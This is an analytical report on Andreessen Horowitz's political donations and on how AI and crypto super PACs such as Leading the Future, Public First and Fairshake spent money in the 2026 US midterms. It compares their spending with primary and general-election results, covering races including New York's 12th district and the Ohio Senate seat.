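Some of the firm's people took government jobs. Trump made Sriram Krishnan, a former general partner, a White House adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a longtime managing partner, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, which oversees the federal workforce but does not regulate technology. Trump also nominated Brian Quintenz, head of policy at the firm's crypto arm, to chair the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which would gain power over crypto under the CLARITY Act. The White House withdrew that nomination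 in 2025 after Tyler Winklevoss, another crypto donor to Trump, opposed it.

It is hard to separate the effect of the donations from that of the endorsement, the advice or shared beliefs. A new administration would want experts from the technology industry even if they had never donated, and most investors and executives who publicly backed Trump in 2024 also gave money. Quintenz's defeat shows that even a close ally of the president could lose to a rival in the same industry.

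### Did the administration turn against the firm in June 2026?

Masnick argued in June 2026 that Trump was doing what the founders had accused Biden of planning. On June 12, the government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Anthropic is complying with a government order* (Chen, 2026) reports that the order included Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, 2026), but disputed the reasoning behind the order.

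The Commerce Department issued the order after officials reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards, according to Chow's *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (2026). Anthropic said the government had given no specific details of its security concern, according to a Reuters story carried by Deccan Chronicle, *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026). By November, Anthropic was again offering Fable to the public, in a newer version.

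Masnick also notes that in the same month the administration made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6 and was reportedly furious that Meta would not let officials review its models before release.

These actions went against the firm's stated principles because they controlled models before anyone had used them to cause harm. Their effect on the firm's interests is less clear. Anthropic funds Public First, the rival of Leading the Future, so an order against Anthropic did not obviously hurt the firm. The pressure on OpenAI and on Meta, where Andreessen is a director, involved companies with closer ties to the firm.

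Masnick concludes from the founders' silence that they only ever cared about access and power, not AI policy. Silence is weak evidence of motive, because the founders may have disagreed in private, or decided that they would lose the crypto policies they still wanted if they quarreled in public. But the episode is evidence against the idea that the firm controls the administration's AI policy, since officials acted when they saw a security risk, despite the firm's $12 million for MAGA Inc. and its former partner in the White House.

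By September, Senate negotiators were working on a bill that would require AI companies to take care to prevent harm and let the government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bill would also override state AI laws. If Congress took it up, the firm would have to decide whether overriding those laws was worth accepting the kind of federal control over model development that it had opposed for two years.

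## What did the AI money do in the 2026 races?

AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 cycle, according to tracker figures cited in *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026). Leading the Future's network and its rival, Public First, spent about four-fifths of that, and smaller groups spent the rest.

Alex Bores, the New York legislator who was Leading the Future's main target, lost a Democratic primary in June. But the candidate who beat him had also campaigned on AI safety, and most of the candidates the network supported in close races lost in November.

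Public First's network, on the safety side, concentrated its money more than Leading the Future's did. PaidForPolitics, which counts FEC filings through November 11, shows that Leading the Future's two party arms spent money on 51 candidates. They spent $8.2 million against Bores, a House candidate, and $27.9 million supporting the other 50, an average of about $560,000 each. Public First's super PACs spent $26.8 million, including $15 million, more than half, to support Bores.

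### The primary in New York's 12th district

New York's 12th district, in Manhattan, is so heavily Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Bores, a member of the State Assembly, had co-written the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. The act requires large companies that build the most advanced AI models to publish their plans for preventing catastrophic harm, such as a model helping someone make biological weapons. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. a16z wants Congress to override state laws of this kind on model development.

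*AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor* (Shaw, 2026) reported that AI groups had spent more than $2.4 million against Bores by early April. In May, the newsletter article *The Influence Machine* reported that Think Big, Leading the Future's Democratic arm, had spent more than $4.4 million against him. By then, the safety side had spent only $602,208 supporting him. Public First spent nearly all of its $15 million in the last weeks before the vote, while Think Big's total rose to $8.2 million.

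Sataua puts all outside spending on the race at more than $40 million, which made it the most expensive House primary of the cycle. The two AI networks spent somewhat more than half of that, and other groups spent the rest.

Think Big's ads accused Bores, a Democrat, of "enabling ICE and powering their deportations" because he had once worked at Palantir, a data company that supplies software to Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). Bores has said he left Palantir because of that work. *The Influence Machine* notes that Palantir's co-founder, Joe Lonsdale, was one of the network's backers, though his $250,000 went to its Republican arm and so probably did not pay for these ads. The network's largest funders, a16z and its founders, had also given $12 million to Trump's main super PAC, even though the ads attacked Bores for helping Trump's government deport people.

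Attacking a safety law would have been a poor way to win over Manhattan Democrats. Think Big attacked over deportations instead, which was a much better approach, but it means the vote is weak evidence of what voters there think of AI regulation.

Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, another Democrat who campaigned on AI safety. Each camp could find something to like in that result.

Leading the Future set out to make an example of a politician who wrote AI rules, and that politician is not going to Congress. Whether the example worked depends on what other politicians concluded from it. *The Influence Machine* cites AI policy contacts in Washington who said before the vote that advisers were telling members of Congress not to take pro-safety positions. If that advice was common, the campaign had some effect before anyone voted.

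Public First could argue that Leading the Future spent $8.2 million without gaining an ally, because the seat went to someone whose views on AI are similar to Bores's. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thought the money had drawn more attention to AI as a political issue. The race also made national news, and in May Semafor described it as a proxy battle over AI regulation.

Leading the Future's spending deters legislators from writing AI safety laws less than the group would like. Bores's supporters in Public First outspent Think Big by almost two to one, so a legislator who writes such a law can now expect wealthy supporters as well as wealthy opponents. No comparable network defended Katie Porter or Sherrod Brown when Fairshake opposed them in 2024. But Bores lost despite $15 million in support, and a cautious politician may decide it is safer to avoid the subject.

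Leading the Future did not repeat the experiment. Its arms spent nothing against any other federal candidate for the rest of the cycle.

### The other primaries

Texas and North Carolina held their primaries on March 3, and Illinois followed two weeks later. By April 9, AI groups had won nearly all the races they had spent money on, according to Shaw. Many of their candidates were already favorites, so the win rate alone is weak evidence that the money helped.

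Leading the Future had one clear success and one clear failure in Illinois. Think Big spent $1.1 million supporting Melissa Bean, a former member of Congress who won the Democratic primary in the 8th district. It also supported Jesse Jackson Jr., who lost in the 2nd district, with $1.4 million, more than it spent for any other Democrat in the country.

In Texas, the Republican arm, American Mission, supported three candidates for open seats: Chris Gober ($748,000), Tom Sell ($579,000) and Jessica Hart Steinmann ($511,000). In North Carolina's 1st district, the network spent $509,000 to help Laurie Buckhout win the Republican nomination.

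Its other large sums included $1.2 million for Representative Julia Letlow, a Republican running for the Senate in Louisiana, and $1.1 million each for two Democrats, Ben McAdams in Utah and Representative Ritchie Torres in New York. In Kentucky, American Mission spent $883,000 supporting Andy Barr, who won the Republican Senate primary. Crypto super PACs also supported Barr, as White (2026) notes in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

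Public First also spent most of its money on primaries. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) reports that only two candidates besides Bores had received over $1 million from groups skeptical of AI by late October. They were Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat who narrowly won her primary, and Carlos De La Cruz, a Texas Republican. The network also spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama.

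A primary victory in a safe seat is valuable to an AI group because the winner will almost certainly go to Congress and may stay there for decades. Few people vote in these primaries, so $500,000 buys a lot of attention. The McAdams and Gober races were more typical of Leading the Future's spending than the Bores race was, and they attracted much less national coverage. If the network's money has bought it any lasting goodwill in Congress, it was probably in races like theirs.

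### The general election

Spending fell sharply after the primaries. The two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, according to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), an analysis of FEC records for The Intercept. By late October, they had spent $8.5 million on the general election, according to The Intercept's *How AIPAC and AI Spent Their Money This Midterm Election* (2026). Sledge found that contested general election races had received 5% of the AI groups' direct spending, which works out to about $3 million.

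Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by October 26. Stan reports that WIRED counted a final total of about $10 million, mostly in safe seats.

South Carolina's Senate race was the main exception. American Mission and Building the Future, the network's super PAC for candidates who favor data centers, spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican, Darline Graham. Rouhandeh gives a lower total of $4.5 million, and White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, gives nearly $4.1 million. The $4.8 million figure is the best supported because it is the sum of the $2.3 million that PaidForPolitics lists for American Mission and Building the Future's $2.5 million. Some of the money helped Graham in a primary runoff, so less than that was spent on the general election.

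The table combines Sataua's tally for Fortune with White's results. It covers the main close races in which either network supported or opposed a candidate. The amounts are for the whole cycle.

| Race | Network | What it spent | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Montana 1st district | Leading the Future | $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | Lost, 45.7% to 51.5% when he conceded |
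| North Carolina 1st district | Leading the Future | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | Lost, 46.8% to 50.1% when she conceded |
| Florida 25th district | Leading the Future | $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (D) | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida 25th district | Public First | $857,000 for Scott Singer (R) | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Alabama 2nd district | Public First | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (R), in the primary | Lost |
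| Colorado 8th district | Public First | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R) | Evans lost |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First | $274,000 for Pete Ricketts (R) | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |

Leading the Future spent about $6.2 million on the four candidates it supported in these races, and only 4% of that went to a winner. About a third of Public First's $2.7 million went to the winning side.

Party explains these results better than AI policy does. *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* (Friedman, 2026) reports that the Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats. Both Democrats who benefited from the spending in the table won, and five of the six Republicans the networks supported lost, regardless of which network supported them. The sixth, Ricketts, faced an independent.

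Florida's 25th district was the only race in the table where the networks supported opposing candidates. Public First spent more than three times as much as Leading the Future, but its candidate lost to Moskowitz. Moskowitz was a sitting Democrat in an excellent year for Democrats, so his win is no better evidence of voters' views on AI policy than the other results.

Public First nevertheless called the elections "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts." This is partly right, since the industry's allies lost and a Democratic Congress is less likely to pass the law that a16z wants. But Public First also lost some of the races it spent heavily on, and there is little sign that its spending caused the Republican defeats.

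Smaller AI groups did no better with Republicans. Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, had about $2 million in AI money and spent most of it supporting Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, all of whom lost. In Kansas, it ran an ad that promoted AI and warned that left-wing politicians such as Bernie Sanders would regulate it "for their benefit." In North Carolina, the Guardrails Alliance spent $612,000 against Buckhout, more than Leading the Future had spent helping her win the primary.

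Leading the Future's record looks much better in a figure from PaidForPolitics. In general election races with a declared winner, 69% of the $6.8 million spent by the group's two party arms supported the winner. That figure includes safe seats and excludes Building the Future, which spent all its money, $2.5 million, on Graham. Including that spending lowers the share to about half.

Leading the Future's candidates lost by 3.3 percentage points in North Carolina, 4.4 in South Carolina and 5.8 in Montana. These races were close for American elections, but it isn't obvious that a few more weeks of ads would have changed the results, especially when both parties were already spending heavily.

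### Data centers on the ballot

A Gallup survey published in spring 2026 found that 70% of Americans opposed building a data center in their area, according to Semafor. In September, a CNN poll found that more than 75% had fears or concerns about the growth of AI, as Rouhandeh reported. On November 3, voters rejected data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Stan.

The ballot measures are the strongest evidence of the three, because people were making a decision instead of answering a pollster. They probably overstate national opposition, since a place is more likely to hold such a vote if residents are already angry about a project. Even so, a result of 40 to 1 leaves little doubt that these projects are unpopular in the places where they become an issue.

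In South Carolina, the Democratic candidate, Annie Andrews, called her opponent, Darline Graham, "Data Center Darline," making the AI industry's support for Graham a reason to vote against her. Building the Future started advertising in mid-October, when opposition to data centers was already well known, and its ads may have helped Andrews make her point. Graham might have lost anyway, because Republicans also lost Senate seats in states where AI groups spent little or nothing.

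The data center issue hurt Republicans more than Democrats because the parties had taken different sides. Newsweek scored members of Congress on data centers from one (skeptic) to five (booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97, according to Rouhandeh, who adds that the Trump administration had built its economic program around AI. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) also reports that opposition to data centers helped shape important races.

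Voters can oppose data centers without supporting the rules that Leading the Future fights. They may object to noise, water use or higher electricity bills and have no opinion on whether states should regulate the development of AI models. A politician could satisfy them by blocking a building permit and still vote for a single set of national AI rules. But the two issues are hard to separate in a campaign, because once voters dislike the industry, its money becomes a liability for any candidate who benefits from it, whatever the money was meant to achieve.

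### Why the spending fell

Sledge and the campaign finance observers he interviewed think the super PACs avoided close races because they realized how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group opposed to corporate money in politics, said the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout." Sledge also noticed that general election candidates were competing to appear more supportive of AI safety and regulation. This was the opposite of what Leading the Future wanted and of what members of Congress were reportedly being advised to do in May.

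Leading the Future might have cut its spending after June even if AI had been popular. A group that wants allies in safe seats spends most of its money on primaries. Close general election races also decide which party controls Congress, so a network that wants votes from both parties makes powerful enemies if it spends heavily on the losing side.

The backlash probably still mattered, because Leading the Future's network held back even though it had $34 million in cash in October, enough to pay for several more campaigns the size of the one for Graham. The network had spent $8.2 million attacking a candidate in June, but it attacked nobody in the general election.

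Sledge thinks safe seats may have suited the groups' purpose because a few friends in Congress can be enough to stop regulation. They can delay a bill in committee, but they are less useful for passing one. a16z needs Congress to pass a bill, because state AI laws stay in force if Congress does nothing.

### "Clearly not working"

OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told Politico in early October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, according to Stan. Huxiu's *Sam Altman专访* (2026), a Chinese digest of the interview, adds that Altman said such spending did not make the public feel better about AI, and that many people in the industry were not listening to criticism. He also said he no longer gave money to any candidate.

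The remark stood out because OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, was one of Leading the Future's largest donors. Altman had reasons to distance himself, since the donation had angered OpenAI's staff and news had come out only days earlier that Brockman would give no more. OpenAI had already stressed in *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* that it had never donated to a super PAC or a candidate.

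Altman was also judging the money by a standard that Leading the Future never set for itself. The network wanted friendly members of Congress and one national AI law, and it could in principle get both while the public still disliked AI. Fairshake's approach depended on few voters caring about crypto, but by 2026 many voters cared about AI, and politicians noticed. In October, *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported that AI leaders were becoming a serious political liability in Washington.

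### What Leading the Future has left

Leading the Future did not respond when The Intercept asked about its change of tactics shortly before the election, according to Bot Mutiny. The network could best defend its record by citing the defeat of Bores, whom it opposed. It could also cite the primaries its candidates won, including Bean's, and the allies it supported in safe seats who will sit in the next Congress. At its launch, it promised to oppose politicians who wanted to hold back AI, and by that test it succeeded in the only race where it seriously tried.

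The case is weaker if success means a better chance of passing the law the network wants. Lasher will hold the seat that Bores sought. Graham, Flint and Buckhout will not be in Congress, and the Republicans, who received most of the network's spending in support of candidates, have lost both chambers. The Democrats it helped, such as Moskowitz and Torres, may now be more useful to it than the Republicans it backed.

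The network ended the cycle with just over $20 million, according to Stan. That would pay for two more campaigns like the one against Bores, with a few million dollars left over. Fairshake had a much larger reserve soon after the 2024 election. The Brockmans are no longer giving, so the network will depend even more on a16z and its founders if it is to spend on the same scale in 2028.

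## What did the crypto money do in the 2026 races?

Fairshake spent $154.5 million on the 2026 elections and reported a success rate of about 92%. Most of its wins came in races where its candidates were already favorites, and about half of its money went to losing campaigns. More than a third of the total went to Ohio, where Sherrod Brown won a Senate seat two years after Fairshake took credit for his defeat.

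### The $170 million, and a16z's part of it

Crypto super PACs together spent $170.5 million on 100 House and Senate seats, according to *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (White, 2026). In 2024, they spent about $133 million on 67 seats. Median spending per seat fell from $817,000 to $367,000, and they spent about $150,000 on each of 26 seats. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) puts the industry's spending at roughly $200 million, but White's figure is easier to check because it comes from FEC filings.

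Fairshake and its two party affiliates accounted for 91% of the $170.5 million. The rest came from smaller groups with other backers. The Winklevoss twins, who founded the exchange Gemini, supplied nearly all of Digital Freedom Fund's money, and the financial firm Cantor Fitzgerald gave $10 million to Fellowship PAC, as Duong reports.

a16z was the third-largest of Fairshake's three main donors. Citation Needed's *FairShake* lists $147.1 million in new money for the cycle, including $64.3 million from Coinbase, $48.5 million from Ripple and $24 million from a16z, or 16%. That leaves out the firm's gift of over $23 million in November 2024, which was almost certainly part of the $64 million that, according to White, Fairshake had left over from 2024. With that gift included, a16z supplied $47.5 million of about $211 million, or 23%.

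The firm therefore paid for roughly a fifth of Fairshake's campaigns. Its share of the spending comes to between $25 million and $35 million.

Crypto groups spent $125.5 million to help Republicans and $45 million to help Democrats, and most of the money for Democrats was spent on primaries. In 2024 the industry spent about $10 million each to help the Democrats Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego win Senate general elections. White found that in 2026 it spent no more than about $1 million on any Democrat in a general election. Fairshake's largest general election expenditures were therefore all meant to help Republicans, in a very good year for Democrats.

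### Ohio

The Ohio race was a special election for the Senate seat that JD Vance gave up to become vice president. Jon Husted, a Republican, held the seat by appointment. Brown, who had lost Ohio's other seat in 2024, ran against him.

Fairshake stepped up its campaign after the Senate blocked the crypto market structure bill on September 15. Within a week it confirmed it would spend $30 million against Brown, according to Raw Story's *Panicked crypto bros lash out against familiar foe* (2026). Its Republican affiliate, Defend American Jobs, spent about $24 million on the race in September, including $18.6 million to support Husted, according to FEC filings cited in Tomlin's *Crypto PACs spend big on Ohio Senate race* (2026). In October Fairshake added $9 million, bringing its total above $55 million, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Crypto Megadonors Up Spending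 to Beat Sherrod Brown* (2026).

Fairshake spent $36.9 million supporting Husted and $19.7 million opposing Brown. Spending by other crypto groups brought the industry's total to about $64 million, which White calls the most it has ever spent on one race.

*In Ohio, Crypto Revenge Spending Runs Into a Data Center Backlash* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes the campaign as punishment for the Senate Democrats who had voted down the bill. The timing fits, but Brown was out of the Senate and could not vote on it. A simpler motive was to keep him out, since he had chaired the Banking Committee and would probably help write the next bill. A week before the election, Davis-Diver also warned that money from the technology industry might hurt Husted more than it helped.

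Lang and Price wrote that Brown won "decisively." The Digital Chamber, a crypto trade group, called the result a major setback and said Brown's priorities might shape the Democrats' policy on digital assets, according to EconoTimes' *Brown’s Ohio Win Is a Setback for Crypto, Digital Chamber Says* (2026).

White recalls that after Brown lost in 2024, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate." The industry spent about $40 million against him that year and 60% more in 2026, when he won. Brown faced a different opponent in 2026 and the country had turned towards the Democrats, so comparing the two races can't isolate the effect of the spending. But his win makes Fairshake's claim about 2024 harder to believe, because national politics can explain both results and crypto spending can't explain why he did better when the industry spent more. The ads may still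 have narrowed his lead in 2026.

### The other large bets

The table shows where else the money went. The Illinois and Florida amounts cover all crypto super PACs, though most or all of that money was Fairshake's. The other amounts are Fairshake's alone.

| Race | Spending | Outcome for Fairshake |
|---|---|---|
| Ohio Senate | $56.6 million for Jon Husted (R) and against Sherrod Brown (D) | Lost |
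| Nebraska Senate | $13.5 million against Dan Osborn (independent) | Won |
| Alabama Senate, primary | $12.2 million for Barry Moore (R) | Won |
| Illinois Senate, primary | $10.3 million against Juliana Stratton (D) | Lost |
| Kentucky Senate, primary | $7.2 million for Andy Barr (R) | Won |
| Texas 18th district, primary | $6.5 million for Christian Menefee (D) | Won |
| Maryland 5th district, primary | $5.3 million for Adrian Boafo (D) | Won |
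| Illinois 7th district, primary | $2.5 million against La Shawn Ford (D) | Lost |
| Florida 24th district, primary | $2.1 million against Oliver Gilbert (D) | Lost |
| Wisconsin 1st and Michigan 4th districts | About $2 million in all for Bryan Steil (R) and Bill Huizenga (R) | Lost both |

White counts $58.6 million in Fairshake spending on its three competitive general election losses. Subtracting Ohio leaves $2 million for Steil and Huizenga. IBTimes UK's *Crypto's Political Machine Targets 32 House Seats With Millions* (2026) reports that Fairshake had planned to spend $1 million on each of six House incumbents, which would be consistent with $1 million for each of the two. Crypto groups together spent $1.9 million on the Wisconsin race.

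Steil chaired the House subcommittee on digital assets, so the industry lost an experienced ally when he was defeated. The chair would have passed to a Democrat even if he had won, because Democrats won the House.

*Crypto PACs spent $170 million on the midterms* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that Fairshake helped Pete Ricketts survive an unexpectedly strong challenge from Osborn in Nebraska. This was the network's best general election result, and its money may have mattered more there than in races that attract the parties' largest budgets. But the gain for crypto policy was smaller than the cost suggests. White notes that Osborn had also spoken well of crypto, so Fairshake probably spent $13.5 million to keep a proven supporter on the Banking Committee rather than take a chance on Osborn.

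### Better results in the primaries

Crypto super PACs spent $48.5 million on competitive primaries and runoffs, including $30.8 million (64%) backing candidates who won. Of that $30.8 million, $29.2 million backed candidates who also won their general elections in November.

Some of these winners had other advantages. Trump had endorsed Moore in Alabama. In Texas, Menefee defeated Al Green, a Democratic critic of crypto, but Duong reports that many observers had thought from the start that Menefee was very likely to win. If they were right, much of the $6.5 million bought credit for a win that would probably have happened without it.

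Fairshake did worst when it tried to defeat a candidate. It opposed Stratton, the Illinois lieutenant governor, who was running for the seat of Dick Durbin, a retiring crypto skeptic. Her two main rivals, Robin Kelly and Raja Krishnamoorthi, had each voted for at least one bill the industry liked. Stratton won the primary by nearly eight points and the seat in November. Ford and Gilbert, whom Fairshake also opposed, won their primaries and general elections too.

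Crypto groups stopped supporting some Democrats they had helped in 2024. Representative Dan Goldman of New York had voted for the market structure bill, and Fairshake's Democratic affiliate had spent over $150,000 to help him in 2024. It spent nothing on his 2026 primary, which he lost to Brad Lander, a critic of crypto. In Alabama's 2nd district, the industry had helped elect Democrat Shomari Figures in 2024. In 2026, crypto groups spent over $200,000 opposing him and supporting his Republican opponent, but Figures kept his seat.

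### Eighty-six winners in 93 races

A Fairshake spokesman told the newsletter Crypto In America that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races in 2026, or 92.5%. After the 2024 election, Fairshake cited a similar rate, 91%, as proof that "the voters last year were clear" about crypto.

White divides the 2026 races by how close they looked beforehand. In general elections, she calls a race competitive if the Cook Political Report, which forecasts elections, rated it a toss-up or leaning slightly to one side. In primaries, she relies on polls. By her count, Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favorites and 10 of the 18 competitive races (56%).

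Her totals are 84 wins in 92 races, or 91.3%, which is two fewer wins and one fewer race than Fairshake counts. Leaving out one race and scoring another as a loss instead of a win would be enough to produce this gap. The omitted race may be one without a declared winner or one where the candidate withdrew, since White's data on crypto spending include both kinds. The race scored differently may be one where Fairshake's candidate won the primary and lost in November. The gap changes the success rate by only about one percentage point.

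Counting dollars changes the result much more. Fairshake spent about $73 million on the losses in the table above, or 47% of its spending, which matches White's estimate that about half of the $154.5 million backed losers. The table below uses her data for all crypto super PACs to show where the industry's money succeeded. Its competitive rows include a few underdogs, and it omits about $400,000 spent on contests without a declared winner.

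| Type of contest | Won | Lost | Money behind winners | Money behind losers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primary, candidate favored | 49 | 0 | $28.1 million | $0 |
| Primary, competitive | 11 | 6 | $30.8 million | $17.9 million |
| General election, candidate favored | 31 | 0 | $10.4 million | $0 |
| General election, competitive | 1 | 7 | $13.5 million | $69.5 million |
| All | 92 | 13 | $82.8 million | $87.4 million |

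Candidates backed by the industry won 88% of these contests, and 49% of its money went to those winners. In competitive general elections, only 16% of its money went to winners. The industry's perfect record among favorites slightly overstates its success, because four of the favorites who won primaries with crypto support lost in November.

### What a donor with no influence would have scored

If Fairshake's ads had changed no votes, its 74 favorites would still have won. If each of the 18 competitive races was a coin toss, the network could also expect to win nine of those, for a total of 83 out of 92, or 90%. By White's count, it won 84. Eighteen coin tosses produce ten or more heads about 41% of the time, so the extra win is no evidence that the money worked.

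A donor who spent only on evenly matched races and raised each candidate's chance of winning from 50% to 60% would change the result in one race out of ten. That is a very large effect for political advertising, but the donor's success rate would be only 60%. By Fairshake's measure, this donor would look much worse than one whose money had no effect.

A group can also raise its win rate cheaply by supporting candidates in safe races. At $150,000 each, 26 safe races cost $3.9 million, about 7% of what Fairshake spent in Ohio. In October the network announced that it would support 32 House incumbents, all but four in safe seats, according to White (2026) in *Issue 111*.

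White's method could miss some of the money's influence. If early advertising turns an unknown candidate into the favorite, a later poll will make the race look safe and the money look unnecessary. That could have happened in some primaries, but probably not with the 28 incumbents in safe seats, who would have been favorites without Fairshake.

The losses don't prove that the money had no effect, because a candidate can gain votes from advertising and still lose. Ohio alone accounts for most of the money spent in losing races. The success rate by dollar mainly reflects the failure of Fairshake's largest bet, in a year when most Republicans in close races also lost.

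### The threat after Ohio

Lang and Price reported that the industry's expensive losses had led lobbyists to question whether it had backed the right candidates. White argues that lawmakers now have much less reason to fear Fairshake.

Fairshake's record of attacks supports her. It spent about $49 million on ads against candidates, roughly $34 million of it against Brown, Stratton, Ford and Gilbert, who will all serve in the next Congress. Osborn was the only target of a multimillion-dollar attack who lost. A success rate based on 93 races doesn't show this, because most of those races involved no attack.

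Fairshake still has enough money to repeat the Ohio campaign. Citation Needed lists $67.4 million in cash, though that figure may predate some of the last ads. Subtracting the network's election spending from the money it raised and carried over leaves about $57 million, before staff and other costs. Both amounts are close to the $64 million left over from 2024.

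## Is the firm "buying elections"?

In June 2026, John O'Farrell, a former partner of Andreessen Horowitz, accused the firm of helping to fund a campaign of intimidation. In a New York Times essay, *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, O'Farrell (2026) wrote that Leading the Future existed "to intimidate politicians" who tried too hard to regulate AI.

Other critics say the firm and its allies are "buying elections." The phrase covers the four charges in the table. The 2026 results count against the first, and the facts mostly support the last. The other two are harder to judge, because legislators who act out of fear and officials who act out of gratitude rarely say so.

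| Charge | Reply | What the dispute is about |
|---|---|---|
| Money decides who wins | Ads can only persuade, and voters often reject the candidates they favor | Mostly facts |
| The threat of money silences legislators | Every political group works against its opponents, and the other side spends heavily too | Facts, and which threats are legitimate |
| Money buys access and favors | Large companies already have access, and startups need a voice | Facts, and who deserves a hearing |
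| Voters don't learn what the ads are really about | The ads are lawful and name their sponsor, and the largest donors are on the public record | Mostly what voters are owed |

### A former partner's case

O'Farrell was the first general partner the firm hired from outside, in 2010, and he resigned in May 2025. According to the note published with his essay, he still has money in the firm's funds, including large positions in AI and crypto. He will profit if light regulation makes those investments more valuable, so his criticism runs against his financial interest. He also disclosed that he might give money to efforts to expose the AI lobby.

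O'Farrell's main example is the campaign against Alex Bores. By June, Leading the Future had run $6 million of ads that hardly mentioned AI, and O'Farrell thought other legislators would draw the lesson: "Touch A.I. regulation, and we will come for you, too." He was a partner when the firm funded Fairshake, which he says pioneered this approach, but he left three months before Leading the Future was announced. His account of the group's purpose is an informed interpretation of its behavior, and he presents it as his own view.

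O'Farrell agrees with his former colleagues that bad rules could hobble AI and that politicians have made ill-informed attempts to regulate technology. But he would rather the industry spent its money on courses that teach politicians and the public about AI, on experiments in public services and on policy institutes.

The firm's main statements about its political giving are older than his essay, so they answer the charge in general rather than him.

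### Deciding who wins

The Campaign Legal Center argued in a September study that a super PAC's spending can decide who can run a serious campaign, who wins a close race and how the winner votes. The center counts over $180 million that AI companies, executives and investors, including Andreessen and Horowitz, gave to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups. That total covers money for political influence in general, not just elections. If it includes Anthropic's $40 million, more than a fifth of it came with a condition against using it to influence an election.

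The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* makes a bolder version of the claim. It reports that political consultants in Silicon Valley said Andreessen's approach had "basically worked" in 2024, and it expects the approach to work again and leave Andreessen owning "every politician twice over." The argument starts from the puzzle of why rich industries such as oil spend so little of their revenue on politics. If everyone else spends little, a billionaire who spent a meaningful part of a fortune might be able to take over.

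The 2026 election results count against that prediction. Fairshake spent $56.6 million in Ohio and lost, and most of the candidates Leading the Future supported in close races also lost.

Strategists in both parties also doubt that money decides elections. The candidate who spends more wins over 90% of House races, but Lake found consultants who think this is because money goes to candidates who are already likely to win. Christopher Lee, formerly a regional director at the House Democrats' campaign committee, said of the races it funded, "The money followed the polling." Maggie Paulin, who works for a Republican firm, has written that "donor dollars are not destiny."

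The center's point about who can run a serious campaign is harder to test against election results. People decide whether to run many months before an election, and the results don't include anyone who stayed out for fear of an $8 million attack.

Many critics would object even if the money changed no election result. In *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a study for Public Citizen, Claypool (2026) argues that corporate money drowns out "real voters and real people." Claypool counts $517 million in disclosed corporate contributions to super PACs and similar committees, nearly triple the total for the whole 2022 cycle. By about August, another quarter's filings had raised the figure to $646 million, according to Public Citizen's *New Report Exposes Unprecedented Corporate Spending in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026).

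Claypool puts a16z first among corporate donors from crypto, technology and online betting, with $51.65 million, a tenth of all the corporate money in the June count. $50 million of it went to Leading the Future. Claypool infers that the firm has shifted its priorities from crypto to AI. But the firm also gave Fairshake $24 million in late 2025, which the list leaves out, so a16z has taken up AI without giving up crypto.

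Defenders answer the complaint that rich donors drown out other people with the Supreme Court's reasoning in Citizens United, that the government may not restrict political speech because the speaker is rich. No election result can settle this disagreement. Critics think citizens are not political equals if one donor can be heard a million times as often as another. Defenders think a government that can limit how much people say about politics is more dangerous than any donor.

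### Silencing legislators

The firm has said publicly that it will oppose some politicians. In 2023, Horowitz promised that "every penny" it donated would go to supporting like-minded candidates and opposing those who wanted to "kill America's advanced technological future." In July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz said the firm would support politicians who supported startups, oppose those who opposed startups, and work "in good faith" with those in the middle, who wanted to be supportive but had concerns.

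Bores's case suggests that a legislator with honest doubts about AI has more to fear than that last promise implies. The law he co-wrote applies to large companies that build the most advanced models, so it requires almost nothing of the startups that the firm says it is defending. He looks more like a politician with concerns than an enemy of startups, yet Leading the Future made him its main target. The firm may not have chosen him, but it and its founders supplied two-thirds of the network's disclosed money.

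The way these groups publicize their money also supports O'Farrell's argument. Duong notes that crypto and AI super PACs "frequently boast" to the media about money they haven't spent yet. O'Farrell repeats Leading the Future's claim to have raised over $125 million, far more than its super PACs had reported. Exaggerating a budget can worry legislators even though it pays for no extra ads. But it can also attract other donors, so the boasting doesn't prove that the groups intend to frighten anyone.

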